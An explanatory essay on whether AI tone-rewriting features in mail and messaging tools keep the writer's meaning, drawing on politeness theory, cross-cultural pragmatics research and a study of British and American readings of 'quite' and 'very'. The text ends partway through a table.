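# Do AI tone rewrites keep the writer's meaning, and whose politeness do they follow?

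## What do tone-adjusting assistants do, and how does politeness carry meaning?

In a tone rewrite, also called polishing, a writer asks an AI to reword their message so that it sounds different but says the same thing. The writer types an email or chat message, picks an option such as "Professional" or "Friendly", and receives a new version to send instead. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Grammarly have all built this into the software people write in, usually a click or two from the Send button. The rewording comes from a large language model, a program that has learned to produce plausible text by training on an enormous amount of it.

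In pragmatics, the study of how people use and interpret language in context, politeness is part of what a speaker communicates. A colleague who opens a request with "so sorry to bother you" shows the reader that the favour seems large or the relationship distant. Changing the tone can therefore change the intended meaning, which is everything the writer wants the reader to understand: the facts, how sure the writer is of them, what the writer is asking for, and the attitude behind it.

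The best figures on how much writing involves AI cover public documents rather than private messages. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, cite estimates by Weixin Liang and colleagues that by late 2024 about 18% of consumer complaints to a US financial regulator and 24% of corporate press releases showed signs of help from a language model. They also cite a figure of about 38% for posts on Medium and Quora, compared with under 3% on Reddit. Such estimates are based on statistical traces in the wording, so they include both text that a model drafted from scratch and text that a person wrote and a model polished. They are also two years old, and Chen and Chen describe the share as still rising.

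### What the makers offer

The options in the table come from the makers' instructions: Apple's *Use Writing Tools to write, improve, and summarize content on Mac*, Google's help page for "Help me write" in Gmail, Microsoft's page on rewriting Teams messages with its assistant Copilot, and Grammarly's *Paraphraser agent user guide*. In Outlook, users choose a length and a tone, according to Microsoft's *Draft an email message with Copilot in Outlook*, and a January 2025 Microsoft post lists the choices.

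| Tool | Ready-made tones and styles | Other ways to steer the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Writing Tools (macOS 27) | Friendly, Professional, Concise | A typed request under "Describe a change" |
| Gmail, "Help me write" | Formalize, Friendly, Shorten | A typed instruction, such as "Make it more professional" |
| Teams, personal accounts | Casual, professional, confident, enthusiastic | Length |
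| Outlook drafting | More direct, more casual, more formal | A typed prompt; length |
| Grammarly Paraphraser | Humanize, Academic, Professional, Streamlined, Creative, Simple | A custom "voice" built from the user's own samples |

Grammarly also suggests changes to single sentences to make them sound more personable, positive and confident. None of these ready-made options is called "polite", so politeness is mostly a by-product of choosing "Professional" or "Friendly". Only Outlook's list has an option for more directness.

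Apple is moving away from tone buttons. In June, 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 beta 2 includes Write with Siri* (2026) described a test version in which free-text requests to Siri had replaced the panel containing the "Friendly" and "Professional" buttons. People without the new Siri, a beta version that began in English only, still use Writing Tools, which has the buttons, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*. Free text lets a writer make specific requests, such as "softer, but keep the deadline". This mainly helps writers who already suspect that the rewrite might drop the deadline.

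The makers differ in how much they let the writer specify about the reader. Google advises Gmail users to name the person or group they are writing to, as in an apology to a child's teacher, and Microsoft's 2025 post recommends including details about the recipient in the Outlook prompt. The Teams menu has no option for specifying the reader. Microsoft's *Get email coaching with Copilot in Outlook* describes advice on tone, clarity and "reader sentiment" but no setting for who that reader is. Grammarly lets the writer specify the most. Its *Reader Reactions user guide* describes a tool that lets the user pick a target reader, such as a manager or a client, or have the software infer one from the text. The tool then simulates how that reader might take the message. A separate Grammarly feature, described in *What are Goals?*, has settings for audience, formality and intent. The audience setting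 affects feedback on readability and clarity, while the intent setting has no effect on the suggestions.

Several makers put more work into imitating the writer. Google uses a person's other emails and Drive files to match their tone and style in Gmail drafts. Apple advertises that Siri can match the user's writing style, punctuation and tone in Messages and Mail. Microsoft's *Ask Copilot to make email drafts sound like you* shows Outlook users how to save standing instructions, such as keeping emails "short and direct". But a draft that closely matches the writer's habits can still give the wrong impression to a reader whose habits differ.

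None of these instructions refer to the writer's or the reader's culture. Grammarly's *Select between British English, American English, Canadian English, and Australian English* explains the nearest thing to a cultural setting, a choice of English varieties that also includes Indian English. Grammarly describes this choice as covering spelling, grammar and punctuation. A user in Mumbai can therefore have the software accept Indian spellings, but the description doesn't mention Indian conventions for making or refusing requests.

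Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, explicitly promises to preserve the writer's meaning. Its *Paraphraser* product page advertises a tool that "reworks your writing without changing your message", and Grammarly's *Transforming how the world communicates through AI* invites users to "keep your ideas intact". Neither phrase comes with a definition of "message" or "ideas". Apple, Google and Microsoft promise less and leave the checking to the user. In its 2025 post, Microsoft tells Outlook users to read the draft and make sure it fits their intended message and tone, although its coaching feature also has a button that applies every suggestion at once and regenerates the email. Google warns that its AI features may suggest inaccurate or inappropriate information. In the version of Siri that 9to5Mac tried, a panel let the user compare the text before and after the change. This comparison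 is less useful to writers who asked for help because they found the tone hard to judge.

### A constructed example

The following message and its rewrite are constructed for illustration and do not come from any product. A project manager writes to a colleague:

> I need the figures by Thursday or we miss the filing.

The friendlier version reads:

> Whenever you get a chance, could you share the figures? Thursday would be wonderful.

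Most people would rather receive the second message, but a busy colleague might reasonably respond to it by sending the figures on Friday. Making the wording more courteous also changed the request, and pragmatics has terms for describing how that happens.

### Doing things with words

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people often speak to act rather than to describe. An employee who tells the boss "I resign" resigns by saying so. Austin's successors call this a speech act. Ordering, thanking, promising, refusing and warning are all speech acts, and most workplace messages contain at least one.

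Force is what a speaker does by saying something, and how strongly they do it. "It's cold in here" can be a remark about the temperature or a request to shut the window, and the listener works out which from the situation. "I suggest you see a doctor" and "I insist you see a doctor" both aim to get the listener to a doctor, but the second is stronger and makes it awkward to refuse.

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating it. The philosopher Paul Grice, who introduced the term, gave the example of a professor who writes a reference for a student applying for a job in philosophy. The letter praises the student's English and regular attendance but doesn't mention their ability in philosophy. Readers assume that the professor is trying to be helpful and could have assessed that ability, so they infer that the professor thinks the student is no good at philosophy and would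 rather not write it down. A rewrite that added a warm sentence about the student's promise would keep both stated facts but lose the implicature.

Directness is how openly the wording states what the speaker wants. "Close the window" is direct, while "Were you planning to leave that open?" makes the listener work it out. "Could you close the window?" lies in between. It is grammatically a question about ability, but by convention people understand it as a request.

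Mitigation is wording that softens a request, a refusal or a criticism, as when a reviewer writes "there may be a small problem with your second table" about a table that is plainly wrong. Mitigated wording is often indirect, but either quality can occur without the other. "Close the window for me, would you, if you're up" softens a direct request, while "Some of us are freezing" hints at the same request without softening it.

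Many softening words are difficult for software to rewrite because they can express either tact or real doubt. When "may", "I think" or "should" expresses doubt, it sets the writer's commitment, meaning how firmly the text asserts something. Grammarly illustrates its "confident" tone by changing a sentence that begins "I think we should be able to" so that it begins "We can". This loses nothing if the writer was only being modest, but if the writer was unsure, the reader now has something close to a promise. The original wording doesn't show which was the case. Another of the company's examples weakens a demand instead of strengthening a claim. It changes "Your prompt attention to this is needed" to "I would greatly appreciate your quick attention to this", which turns a stated need into a hope. Grammarly presents both changes as adjustments of tone.

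### Face, and the weight of a request

The most influential explanation of why people soften what they ask for builds on the idea of face, the public self-image that people want others to respect in an interaction. The sociologist Erving Goffman brought the term into social science in the 1950s. An analyst whose manager corrects a figure in front of the whole team loses more face than one corrected in private.

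Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson turned this idea into a theory of politeness, first in 1978 and then in the book *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage* (1987). They divided face into two wants. Positive face is the wish for others' approval and liking. Negative face is the wish to act freely, without others getting in the way. Many ordinary speech acts threaten one or the other: a criticism threatens the hearer's positive face, and a request threatens the hearer's negative face, because it lays a claim to the hearer's time. Brown and Levinson called these face-threatening acts and described five ways of handling one. Applied to the figures, and ordered from the least cautious to the most, they are:

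1. Do it baldly: "Send me the figures by Thursday."
2. Do it with positive politeness, which shows warmth, approval or common ground: "You're brilliant with these spreadsheets. Let's get the figures in by Thursday and we can both relax."
3. Do it with negative politeness, which avoids imposing, through hedges, apologies and indirect wording: "I'm sorry to chase you when you're so busy, but could you possibly send the figures by Thursday?"
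4. Do it off the record, with a hint that the speaker could later deny: "The filing closes on Thursday and there's still a hole where the figures go."
5. Do not do it. The manager asks nobody and works the figures out alone.

The bald version is the clearest and the most likely to annoy. The hint protects both people from an open refusal, but the colleague may miss it. Bald wording isn't always rude, though. Brown and Levinson noted that speakers drop the courtesies when urgency matters more than face. Someone warning another person about an oncoming bus shouts "Look out!", and the bluntness itself signals the urgency.

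To explain which option a speaker picks, Brown and Levinson proposed that people estimate how weighty the act is:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the face-threatening act, D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition, as people in that culture rank it. The greater the weight, the further down the list a speaker will go.

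Brown and Levinson gave no measured values, so the numbers in this example are invented. Each factor runs from 1 to 5, and a speaker uses bald wording for totals up to 5, positive politeness for 6 to 8, negative politeness for 9 to 11, hints for 12 to 14, and silence for 15.

| Request | D | P | R | W | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures by Thursday, from a close teammate | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Bald |
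| A whole quarter's accounts redone over the weekend, from the same teammate | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | Positive politeness |
| Figures by Thursday, from an equal in another office whom the writer has never met | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | Positive politeness |
| Figures by Thursday, from a client's finance director whom the writer has never met | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | Negative politeness |

The figures and the deadline are the same for the teammate, the stranger and the finance director, yet the theory predicts three different totals and two changes of wording. So the correct level of politeness for the Thursday message depends on the writer's relationship with the recipient.

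Readers also infer a request's weight from its wording, so an elaborate apology leads them to assume the weight is high and look for the reason. But the wording alone may not show whether a total of 7 comes from a large favour between friends or a small one between strangers. Too much politeness can therefore mislead readers, just as too little can. If the close teammate receives the message meant for the finance director, they will probably guess that the favour is bigger than it looks, that the manager is being sarcastic, or that something has gone wrong between the two of them.

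Rewriting tools receive very little of the information the formula requires. A Gmail user who names the recipient gives a clue to distance and power, and Grammarly's "manager" setting gives a clue to power. A Teams user who presses "professional" supplies only the message, from which the software might estimate the size of the imposition but has little basis for estimating distance or power. Without those values, the software can only apply some default level of courtesy. Culture complicates this further, since Brown and Levinson expected societies to rank impositions differently, and scholars of Japanese, Chinese and Igbo, among others, have disputed that their theory is universal.

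### Politeness, formality and friendliness

The buttons also blur politeness, formality and friendliness, which the theory helps to distinguish. Politeness is attention to the other person's face. Formality is a matter of register, such as using full forms instead of contractions, titles instead of first names, and "regarding" instead of "about". Friendliness is a show of warmth. It overlaps with positive politeness but not with negative politeness, which often works by keeping a respectful distance.

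Formality, politeness and friendliness are different qualities. "Remit the outstanding balance forthwith" is formal but not polite, while "Hey, sorry to be a pain, any chance you could send that over?" is informal and very polite. "We regret that we are unable to offer a refund" is polite and formal but not friendly. "Mate! Get that report over here, I'm dying!" is friendly, but it would be offensive in the wrong relationship.

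A writer who presses "Formalize" to sound more respectful may get longer words but the same blunt demand. One who presses "Friendly" to sound less abrupt may get exclamation marks that suit a teammate but not a finance director. Some languages build respect into grammar through politeness markers, such as Japanese honorific verb forms, so a writer can hardly compose a sentence without taking a position on their relationship with the reader. English expresses respect more through phrasing, which gives a rewriting tool more room to choose for the writer.

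Anyone who sends the rewritten Thursday message relies on the answers to two questions. Does the new version keep what the writer meant, including the deadline and how much it matters? And whose norms of courtesy does the software apply?

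## How do norms of politeness differ between cultures?

Cultures differ in what they consider polite, so it matters whose norms a tone rewrite follows. Linguists have argued for more than forty years about how deep these differences go. Some hold that people in every society protect face and differ mainly in how much weight they give to a particular request or criticism. Others hold that politeness in languages such as Japanese and Chinese rests on different principles.

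### Two kinds of pragmatic failure

In *Cross-cultural pragmatic failure* (1983), the British linguist Jenny Thomas described the misunderstandings that arise when norms differ. In a pragmatic failure, the hearer understands the words but not the intention or attitude behind them. Thomas distinguished two kinds, which have different causes.

In pragmalinguistic failure, a speaker chooses the wrong words for what they mean, often by carrying over a phrase from their first language. Russian speakers use *konechno*, which dictionaries translate as "of course", as a warm way of saying yes. Suppose an English person asks a Russian visitor whether a restaurant is good. The visitor answers "Of course", meaning "Yes, it certainly is", but the English person hears "What a stupid question".

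In sociopragmatic failure, the speaker misjudges how big the favour is, how close the two people are, or who has the right to ask. Thomas observed that people in Britain could ask a stranger for a match with little ceremony, and that people in the Soviet Union could ask for a cigarette the same way. A Russian who asked for a cigarette just as briefly in London would seem rude. In Brown and Levinson's formula, the cigarette's R, the size of the imposition, differed between the two societies. Thomas pointed out that an observer might not know which kind of failure had occurred. The Russian might have underestimated the favour, or might have judged it correctly but chosen English words that were blunter than intended.

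Thomas thought teachers could correct pragmalinguistic failure fairly easily, because it involves learning conventions. Sociopragmatic failure is harder because it involves beliefs. A learner may know that British people apologise before asking for small things, and think the habit silly. Conventions are also easier for a language model, since its training text contains plenty of evidence that "Of course" can sound curt. That text helps much less in judging how large a favour seems to two particular people.

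Thomas also explained that these failures damage relationships because listeners put a fluent speaker's inappropriate demands down to bad manners. Listeners make allowances for grammatical mistakes, which they recognise as a learner's. An assistant that corrects a writer's grammar but leaves an inappropriate demand in place could therefore make the writer seem ruder than before.

### The request and apology project

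Thomas worked from individual examples, but to compare whole languages, researchers needed many people to make the same request in the same situation. Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper organised such a comparison in the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project and published the main results in their book *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics: Requests and Apologies* (1989).

The project used a discourse completion task, a written questionnaire in which respondents, most of them students, read a short description of a scene and filled in a missing line of dialogue. In one scene, a student's flatmate has left the kitchen in a mess after a party. The student says that friends are coming to dinner and that it is nearly time to start cooking. A blank follows, and then the flatmate agrees to get on with it. Respondents could tell from this reply that the missing line was a successful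 request. Eight scenes called for requests and eight for apologies.

The method gives researchers hundreds of comparable answers, but it records what people think they would say. People filling in a form don't risk annoying anyone and can take as long as they like to choose their words. Their answers are therefore a doubtful guide to conversation, though perhaps a better one to email, which people also write alone.

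The researchers then sorted the requests on a nine-step scale of directness. The wordings in the table are invented examples that apply the scale to the previous section's request for figures.

| Level | How the speaker makes the request | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1. Imperative | Send me the figures by Thursday. |
| Direct | 2. Naming the act | I'm asking you to send the figures by Thursday. |
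| Direct | 3. Naming the act, with a hedge | I'd like to ask you to send the figures by Thursday. |
| Direct | 4. Stating an obligation | You'll have to send the figures by Thursday. |
| Direct | 5. Stating a want or need | I need the figures by Thursday. |
| Conventionally indirect | 6. Suggestion | How about sending the figures by Thursday? |
| Conventionally indirect | 7. Question about ability or willingness | Could you send the figures by Thursday? |
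| Hint | 8. Strong hint | The filing is waiting for your figures. |
| Hint | 9. Mild hint | The filing closes on Thursday. |

The scale covers only the core of the request. The researchers coded softeners such as "please" and "possibly" separately, along with reasons, apologies and forms of address.

Conventionally indirect requests were the most common kind in every language the project compared, but their share varied. Argentinian Spanish speakers used direct forms most often, followed by Hebrew speakers, and Australian English speakers used them least. Directness also varied greatly with the situation. Respondents wrote much more direct requests for a police officer telling a driver to move a car than for someone asking for a lift home.

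Apologies varied less. The researchers looked for five components: an explicit apology, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer to put things right and a promise not to do it again. Elite Olshtain analysed the answers in Hebrew, Australian English, Canadian French and German, and found that speakers of all four combined these components in similar ways when apologising for the same offence. So the project gave some support to both camps.

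### Why the most indirect request isn't the most polite

In *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* (1987), Blum-Kulka asked speakers of Hebrew and English to rate requests for directness and for politeness. Both groups rated conventionally indirect requests, such as "Could you…?", as the most polite. They rated hints as less polite, even though hints were the most indirect requests, and they considered direct requests impolite. These results only partly supported the assumption, often made by theorists, that a request becomes more polite as it becomes less direct.

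The directness ratings help to explain this. On a scale where higher numbers meant less direct, hints averaged 7.1 in Hebrew and 6.4 in English. Conventionally indirect requests averaged 3.0 and 2.7, close to the direct end. People understand "Could you send the figures?" almost as quickly as an order because they have heard the wording so often. In another experiment, Blum-Kulka asked people to interpret sentences such as "Can you open the window?" with no context. Half thought the sentences could be either questions or requests. When the sentences included "please", everyone took them as requests.

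Blum-Kulka concluded that a polite request must neither press the hearer nor make them work to find out what the speaker wants. A conventional question meets both conditions because it seems to let the hearer refuse but leaves no doubt about the request. A hint avoids the pressure but still imposes on the hearer, who has to work out what the request is.

Israelis rated hints as less polite than Americans did, and Blum-Kulka linked this to *dugri* speech, the straight talk that many Israelis associate with sincerity and solidarity. A cautious conclusion is that cultures differ in how much they value clarity, so its part in politeness varies from place to place. A bolder one is that sparing the hearer mental effort is part of politeness everywhere. Blum-Kulka left the choice open because deciding would require comparing many more languages. Korean speakers also don't consistently regard hints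 or suggestions as polite, and they can regard a plain statement of what someone wants as both direct and polite.

So a rewriting tool can't reliably make a message more polite by making it less direct. Changing the request for figures from "I need" to "Could you" would probably please both groups of raters. Changing it further, to "The filing closes on Thursday", would make it less clear and, especially for Israeli readers, less polite.

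### The case against a universal theory

All this work still used Brown and Levinson's idea that people soften acts that threaten face, but Brown and Levinson's strongest critics questioned the idea itself. According to Haugh (2005), most researchers working on languages other than English have concluded that the concept of negative face, the wish to act without interference, is biased towards an Anglo-American view of politeness.

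Sachiko Ide argued in 1989 that Brown and Levinson had described only one sort of politeness, volition, in which a speaker chooses a strategy to reach a goal. Japanese speakers rely more on discernment, or *wakimae*, which means recognising what the situation and the relationship require and speaking accordingly. In 1986, Ide and colleagues had found both principles in Japanese and American English, with discernment more prominent in Japanese and volition in English. In *Roots of the wakimae aspect of linguistic politeness*, Ide later traced discernment to the many Japanese forms that express a speaker's attitude to the context, and to a sense of self that distinguishes between an in-group, *uchi*, and an out-group, *soto*.

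In *Reexamination of the universality of face*, Yoshiko Matsumoto (1988) used the sentence "Today is Saturday" as a test case. A Japanese speaker can say *kyoo wa doyoobi da*, *kyoo wa doyoobi desu* or *kyoo wa doyoobi degozaimasu*. All three state the same fact, but the speaker has to choose an ending based on their relationship with the listener. Telling someone what day it is doesn't threaten anyone's face. If honorifics exist to repair threats to face, practically every Japanese sentence must contain a threat, which Matsumoto found implausible.

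Matsumoto's other main example was a greeting. People who have just met say *doozo yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, conventionally translated as "Pleased to meet you" but literally a request to treat the speaker favourably. Matsumoto argued that the speaker shows deference by imposing, whereas Brown and Levinson had explained deference as a way of avoiding imposition. Matsumoto concluded that Japanese speakers care less about protecting a private territory than about acknowledging their position in relation to others.

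Yueguo Gu made a comparable case for Chinese in *Politeness phenomena in modern Chinese* (1990). Gu described Chinese politeness as a set of social obligations, including modesty about oneself and respect and warmth towards others. In Gu's account of a dinner invitation, the host insists and the guest declines several times before accepting. Brown and Levinson's reasoning implies that each repetition puts more pressure on the guest. Gu instead took the repetition as a sign that the host means it, since a host who gave up after one refusal might seem never to have wanted the guest to come.

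Responses to compliments show a similar difference. In *Chinese Politeness*, Rong Chen describes having compared, in a 1993 study, how Americans and Chinese people responded to compliments. Brown and Levinson's theory accounted for the American responses. The Chinese responses fitted a principle of modesty that the British linguist Geoffrey Leech had proposed in 1983.

Critics of universal theories of politeness included specialists in European languages. Anna Wierzbicka (1985) opened *Different cultures, different languages, different speech acts. Polish vs. English* with a Polish host in Australia who welcomed a distinguished guest by saying "Mrs. Vanessa! Please! Sit! Sit!" The host intended warmth, and a Polish guest would have heard it, but to English speakers the bare imperative sounds like a command to a dog. English speakers heavily restrict their use of the imperative and prefer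 questions and conditionals, such as "Would you like to sit down?" Wierzbicka linked this preference to the value that English-speaking societies place on distance and tolerance, and the Polish preference to spontaneity and affection. Wierzbicka argued that theorists who treated the English pattern as universal were mistaking a local custom for human nature, and that this could harm relations between ethnic groups.

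### The universalists' reply

Brown and Levinson allowed for much of this in 1978, when they wrote that the principles were largely universal but that people applied them differently across cultures and among groups within a culture. They suggested that frank disapproval might threaten face less where people prize sincerity, so their theory would predict Israeli straight talk.

In *Re-examining Politeness, Face and the Japanese Language*, Barbara Pizziconi responded to the Japanese evidence more closely by analysing the parts of the greeting. The word *doozo* usually accompanies invitations and offers. With *doozo*, "open the window" means "feel free to open it", while with *sumimasen*, "excuse me", it becomes a request. The greeting also contains a humble verb form that speakers use for acts that benefit the hearer. A student can use this form when offering to write out the class's email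 addresses for a teacher, but it would sound odd if the student were offering to write an essay for the teacher. Pizziconi therefore read the greeting as a compliment that treats the hearer as important enough to grant favours. This makes it a form of positive politeness, which Brown and Levinson's theory covers.

Pizziconi also disputed the claim that the idea of personal territory is foreign to Japanese speakers. They too use hedges, apologies and indirect questions, and they avoid presuming to know another person's feelings or intentions. But Pizziconi conceded part of the critics' case. Other defenders of the theory had explained honorifics by saying that a superior's power raises the total weight of whatever the speaker says, but they had not explained why "Today is Saturday" should carry any weight at all. Ide and Matsumoto are still more convincing on this point, because some courtesy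 marks a relationship whether or not there is a threat to soften.

In *Politeness*, Leech and Tatiana Larina reject an absolute divide between a collectivist East and an individualist West, and describe the two as positions on a scale. They also reject strict relativism, because without some common pattern it would make no sense to apply the word "politeness" to more than one culture. They judge utterances both in and out of context. "Could you possibly help me?" is more polite than "Help me" out of context, but an utterance can be too polite for its situation, as when someone says "Could I possibly interrupt?" to relatives who are monopolising the conversation.

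Leech and Larina's Russian examples show how the same form can be courteous in one culture and offensive in another. An English host might write that it would be lovely to have a guest over on Saturday, but that it is short notice and the guest mustn't worry if they have other plans. Leech and Larina report that this would sound impolite to a Russian, who could take the excuses as a sign of insincerity. A Russian host would say something closer to "Come to my birthday party. You must come." Both hosts want to honour the guest, the English host by making it easy to refuse and the Russian host by showing how much the guest's company matters.

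Differences between national groups can also shrink when researchers compare the same kind of situation. For *Politeness and in-directness across cultures* (2009), Ogiermann gave speakers of English, German, Polish and Russian the same scenario, partly to test the claim that Slavic languages restrict the use of questions as requests. Speakers of all four languages strongly favoured conventional indirectness. Wierzbicka's Polish host was making an offer, which benefits the guest, so a preference for imperatives in Polish offers needn't extend to requests for favours.

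Researchers who accept much of the criticism still use Brown and Levinson's categories. Chalupnik, in *Realisation of requests and criticisms in Polish and British English*, argues that much of the later cross-cultural research would have been impossible without them. The categories are useful for description, but the theory is harder to test. If the weights for distance, power and imposition can vary by culture, a researcher can usually find weights that fit after seeing the results. For a proper test, researchers have to state the competing explanations in advance and measure how well each one fits the results.

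### A test within English: "quite" and "very"

Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, ran such a test on British and American intensifiers, words that strengthen or weaken a description. Americans tend to use "quite" to strengthen a word, while for many British speakers it can weaken one. The meaning of "quite" might differ between the two countries, or it might be the same in both, and British listeners might discount the word because they expect speakers to be polite.

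In the first experiment, 49 people (23 in the UK and 26 in the US) read short scenes. In one, Amy thanks a friend for baking tips and says, "You've been very helpful." Participants marked on a continuous scale how helpful Amy found the tips. They rated seven descriptions, including "helpful", "boring" and "difficult", both alone and with "slightly", "kind of", "quite", "very" or "extremely". Machino and colleagues then calculated how much each added word changed a person's rating.

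Both nationalities put the five words in the same order of strength, from "slightly" up to "extremely". But the British participants rated "quite" as weaker by 0.28 standard deviations, and "very" as stronger by the same amount. These differences are modest, a little over a quarter of the typical spread of ratings around their average. Ratings of the other three words did not reliably differ. The British participants read "quite" as weaker only in negative descriptions, such as "quite difficult". This is surprising because the usual warning to Americans is about faint praise, such as "quite good".

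The second experiment replaced the conversation with a narrator, who told 39 new participants that the tips were very helpful, so nobody in the scene had a reason to be tactful. If politeness had caused the differences, they should have disappeared. The gap for "very" closed, but the gap for "quite" remained, which suggests that "quite" has a different literal meaning in the two countries.

In the third experiment, 40 people rated how polite Amy was being, and they found phrases such as "slightly helpful" and "kind of helpful" impolite. These ratings helped predict how strongly people in the first experiment had understood each phrase. But British and American participants gave similar ratings overall, and the differences between their ratings did not explain the differences in interpretation (p = 0.60, far from statistical significance).

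### The model behind the comparison

To compare the explanations directly, Machino and colleagues used the rational speech act framework, a family of mathematical models in which listeners work out what speakers mean by reasoning about why they chose their words. In this version, speakers prefer wording with a high utility:

U(w | s) = φᵢ · Uᵢ(w | s) + φₛ · Uₛ(w) − C(w)

Here w is the wording, such as "very helpful", and s is the true state, or how helpful the tips actually were. Uᵢ is informativity, or how likely a listener who took the words literally would be to identify the true state. Uₛ is kindness, for which the researchers used the politeness ratings from the third experiment. C is the effort of producing the wording, which rises when the speaker adds a word. The weights φᵢ and φₛ set how much speakers care about being informative and kind.

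The model turns these utilities into probabilities, so that speakers usually, but not always, choose the wording with the highest utility. The listener then infers the state from the wording by combining how likely a speaker would have been to use those words in each possible state with how common that state is.

An example with invented numbers shows how cost can change an interpretation while literal meanings stay the same. Suppose help is equally likely to be ordinary or great. Taken literally, "helpful" fits both equally well, while "very helpful" implies an 80% probability of great help. Informativity has a weight of 1 and kindness a weight of 0.

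| | "Very" costs nothing | "Very" costs 1.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a speaker says "very helpful" about great help | 62% | 29% |
| Chance that a speaker says "very helpful" about ordinary help | 29% | 9% |
| Listener's estimate that the help was great, after hearing "very helpful" | 68% | 76% |

When adding a word like "very" takes more effort, fewer people do it, and those who do are more likely to have a good reason, so listeners read more into it. Two groups could therefore agree on the literal meanings of the words and still disagree about how much gratitude "very helpful" expresses.

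The researchers fitted nine versions of the model to the first experiment's ratings. Each version allowed different things to vary between the two countries. They scored the versions with AIC and BIC, two standard measures that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Lower scores are better, and BIC penalises complexity more heavily. The most informative comparisons are these:

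| What may differ between the UK and the US | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 22,530 | 22,622 |
| Weight on kindness | 16 | 22,532 | 22,629 |
| Cost and weight on informativity | 17 | 22,507 | 22,611 |
| Meaning of "quite" | 17 | **22,485** | **22,590** |
| Meaning of "very" | 17 | 22,489 | 22,593 |
| Meanings of all the words | 27 | 22,491 | 22,656 |
| Everything | 30 | **22,448** | 22,631 |

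Letting the weight on kindness differ made both scores worse, and removing kindness from the model hardly affected the fit. Differences in literal meaning helped most, and differences in cost and informativity helped somewhat.

However, AIC favours the version in which everything differs, while BIC favours the one in which only "quite" differs. BIC also ranks the version in which everything differs below the one with no national differences. Machino and colleagues conclude that literal meaning and utterance cost both contribute. The evidence for "quite" is solid under both criteria, but the evidence for cost is weaker because it depends on how severely one penalises complexity. The nine versions did not include the obvious compromise, in which only "quite", cost and informativity differ.

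A few unusual raters could also have affected the result, since each experiment had about 20 people from each country. The scenes contained evaluations such as "helpful" and "boring", so the finding doesn't show that politeness norms are unimportant when people make or refuse requests. Machino and colleagues accept that their politeness ratings may have been a poor measure of kindness, perhaps because raters were also reacting to sarcasm or exaggeration.

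Still, the finding identifies a problem that more courtesy wouldn't solve. If a British engineer writes that a repair will be "quite difficult", an American client may expect a harder job than the engineer does. An assistant could make the sentence warmer or more formal without correcting the misunderstanding. Replacing "quite" with "fairly" or "very" would remove the ambiguity, but the assistant would first have to know which the engineer meant.

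### Is "culture" too coarse a unit?

All these comparisons treat a country or a language as a single group. Machino and colleagues acknowledge that politeness varies within the UK and the US by region, class and community, and suggest that averaging across those groups may have hidden its effect. The request project has a similar limitation, since students in one country may have more in common with students elsewhere than with older people in their own country.

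Norms also change over time. In Rong Chen's 1993 study, people in the Chinese city of Xi'an overwhelmingly rejected compliments. When Chen and Dafu Yang repeated the study there nearly two decades later, in *Responding to compliments in Chinese* (2010), most people accepted compliments. Advice based on the first study would have been outdated by the time of the second, and a language model that learned from older descriptions of Chinese culture could make the same mistake.

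Workplaces also have their own norms. Chen cites 1988 research by Charlotte Linde that found that mitigation, or softening what one says, contributed to communication failures in aviation. A co-pilot who hints politely about the fuel may be following the norms of wider society, but crews need to be blunter in the cockpit. The same person can be curt at work and very polite to a new neighbour.

Even when national averages really differ, nationality is a poor predictor of how an individual behaves. Suppose directness follows a bell curve in two countries, with averages a hypothetical 0.3 standard deviations apart. A randomly chosen person from the more direct country would be more direct than a randomly chosen person from the other only about 58% of the time, which is little better than chance.

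Leech and Larina accept that generalising about a culture can be dangerous, but maintain that communities have a common core of habits that researchers can compare. The evidence supports this best when the comparison is specific. For example, "Many Russians think an invitation sounds insincere if it makes declining easy" describes a particular form in a particular situation. A host can act on it by leaving out the ready-made excuses, or by asking a Russian friend to read the invitation first. "Russians are direct" is a stereotype, and it is wrong whenever a Russian asks a favour with a question.

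## What counts as a change of meaning, and can it be measured?

Even a writer who knows what courtesy a reader expects has to check that the courteous version means the same as the original. Meaning has several layers, and a rewrite can keep some while changing others. Two careful people can disagree about whether a rewrite kept the meaning because they are looking at different layers.

### Five layers of meaning

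The facts stated are the message's claims about the world. A rewrite changes them if some situation fits the original but not the rewrite, or the reverse. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) illustrates this test with a passage about a mineral that holds "roughly 1.5 percent water". If an AI editor changes "roughly" to "exactly", a true value of 1.49% would fit the original but contradict the rewrite, so a reader can see that the versions differ without knowing the real value. The test has to run in both directions because a rewrite can also delete information and so allow situations that the original ruled out.

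The same test detects many changes of commitment, since "the effect may persist" allows for the effect to disappear and "the effect will persist" doesn't. It works less well on phrases such as "I think", which describe the writer's state of mind more than the world. For those, it helps to ask whether the writer would have been wrong if the claim turned out to be false. If an invoice went out on Tuesday, a clerk who wrote "The invoice went out on Monday" would owe the reader a correction, while one who wrote "I think it went out on Monday" could fairly reply that they hadn't been sure.

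The test for the force of a request is whether a given response would satisfy both versions. For a refusal, the test is whether the reader could reasonably try again. "I can't take this on" gives the reader no reason to, while "It's a very busy month for me" practically invites them to try again next month.

The writer's stance is their opinion of the subject, such as whether a plan is good or a delay is serious. Researchers can test whether a rewrite changes it by showing each reader either the original or the rewrite and asking how the writer would answer a blunt question about the subject. If readers of the original expect "It's a bad plan" and readers of the rewrite expect "It needs some work", the stance has changed.

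The writer's attitude to the reader includes respect, warmth and impatience. The test for this is to hide the names and ask a stranger how well the writer and reader know each other, which of them has more authority, and how the writer feels about the reader.

Only the test for facts comes close to logical precision. The other four depend on what a reasonable reader would conclude, and reasonable readers can reach different conclusions. The table applies all five tests to the project manager's message, "I need the figures by Thursday or we miss the filing", and its friendlier version, "Whenever you get a chance, could you share the figures? Thursday would be wonderful."

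| Layer | Question | Original | Friendlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
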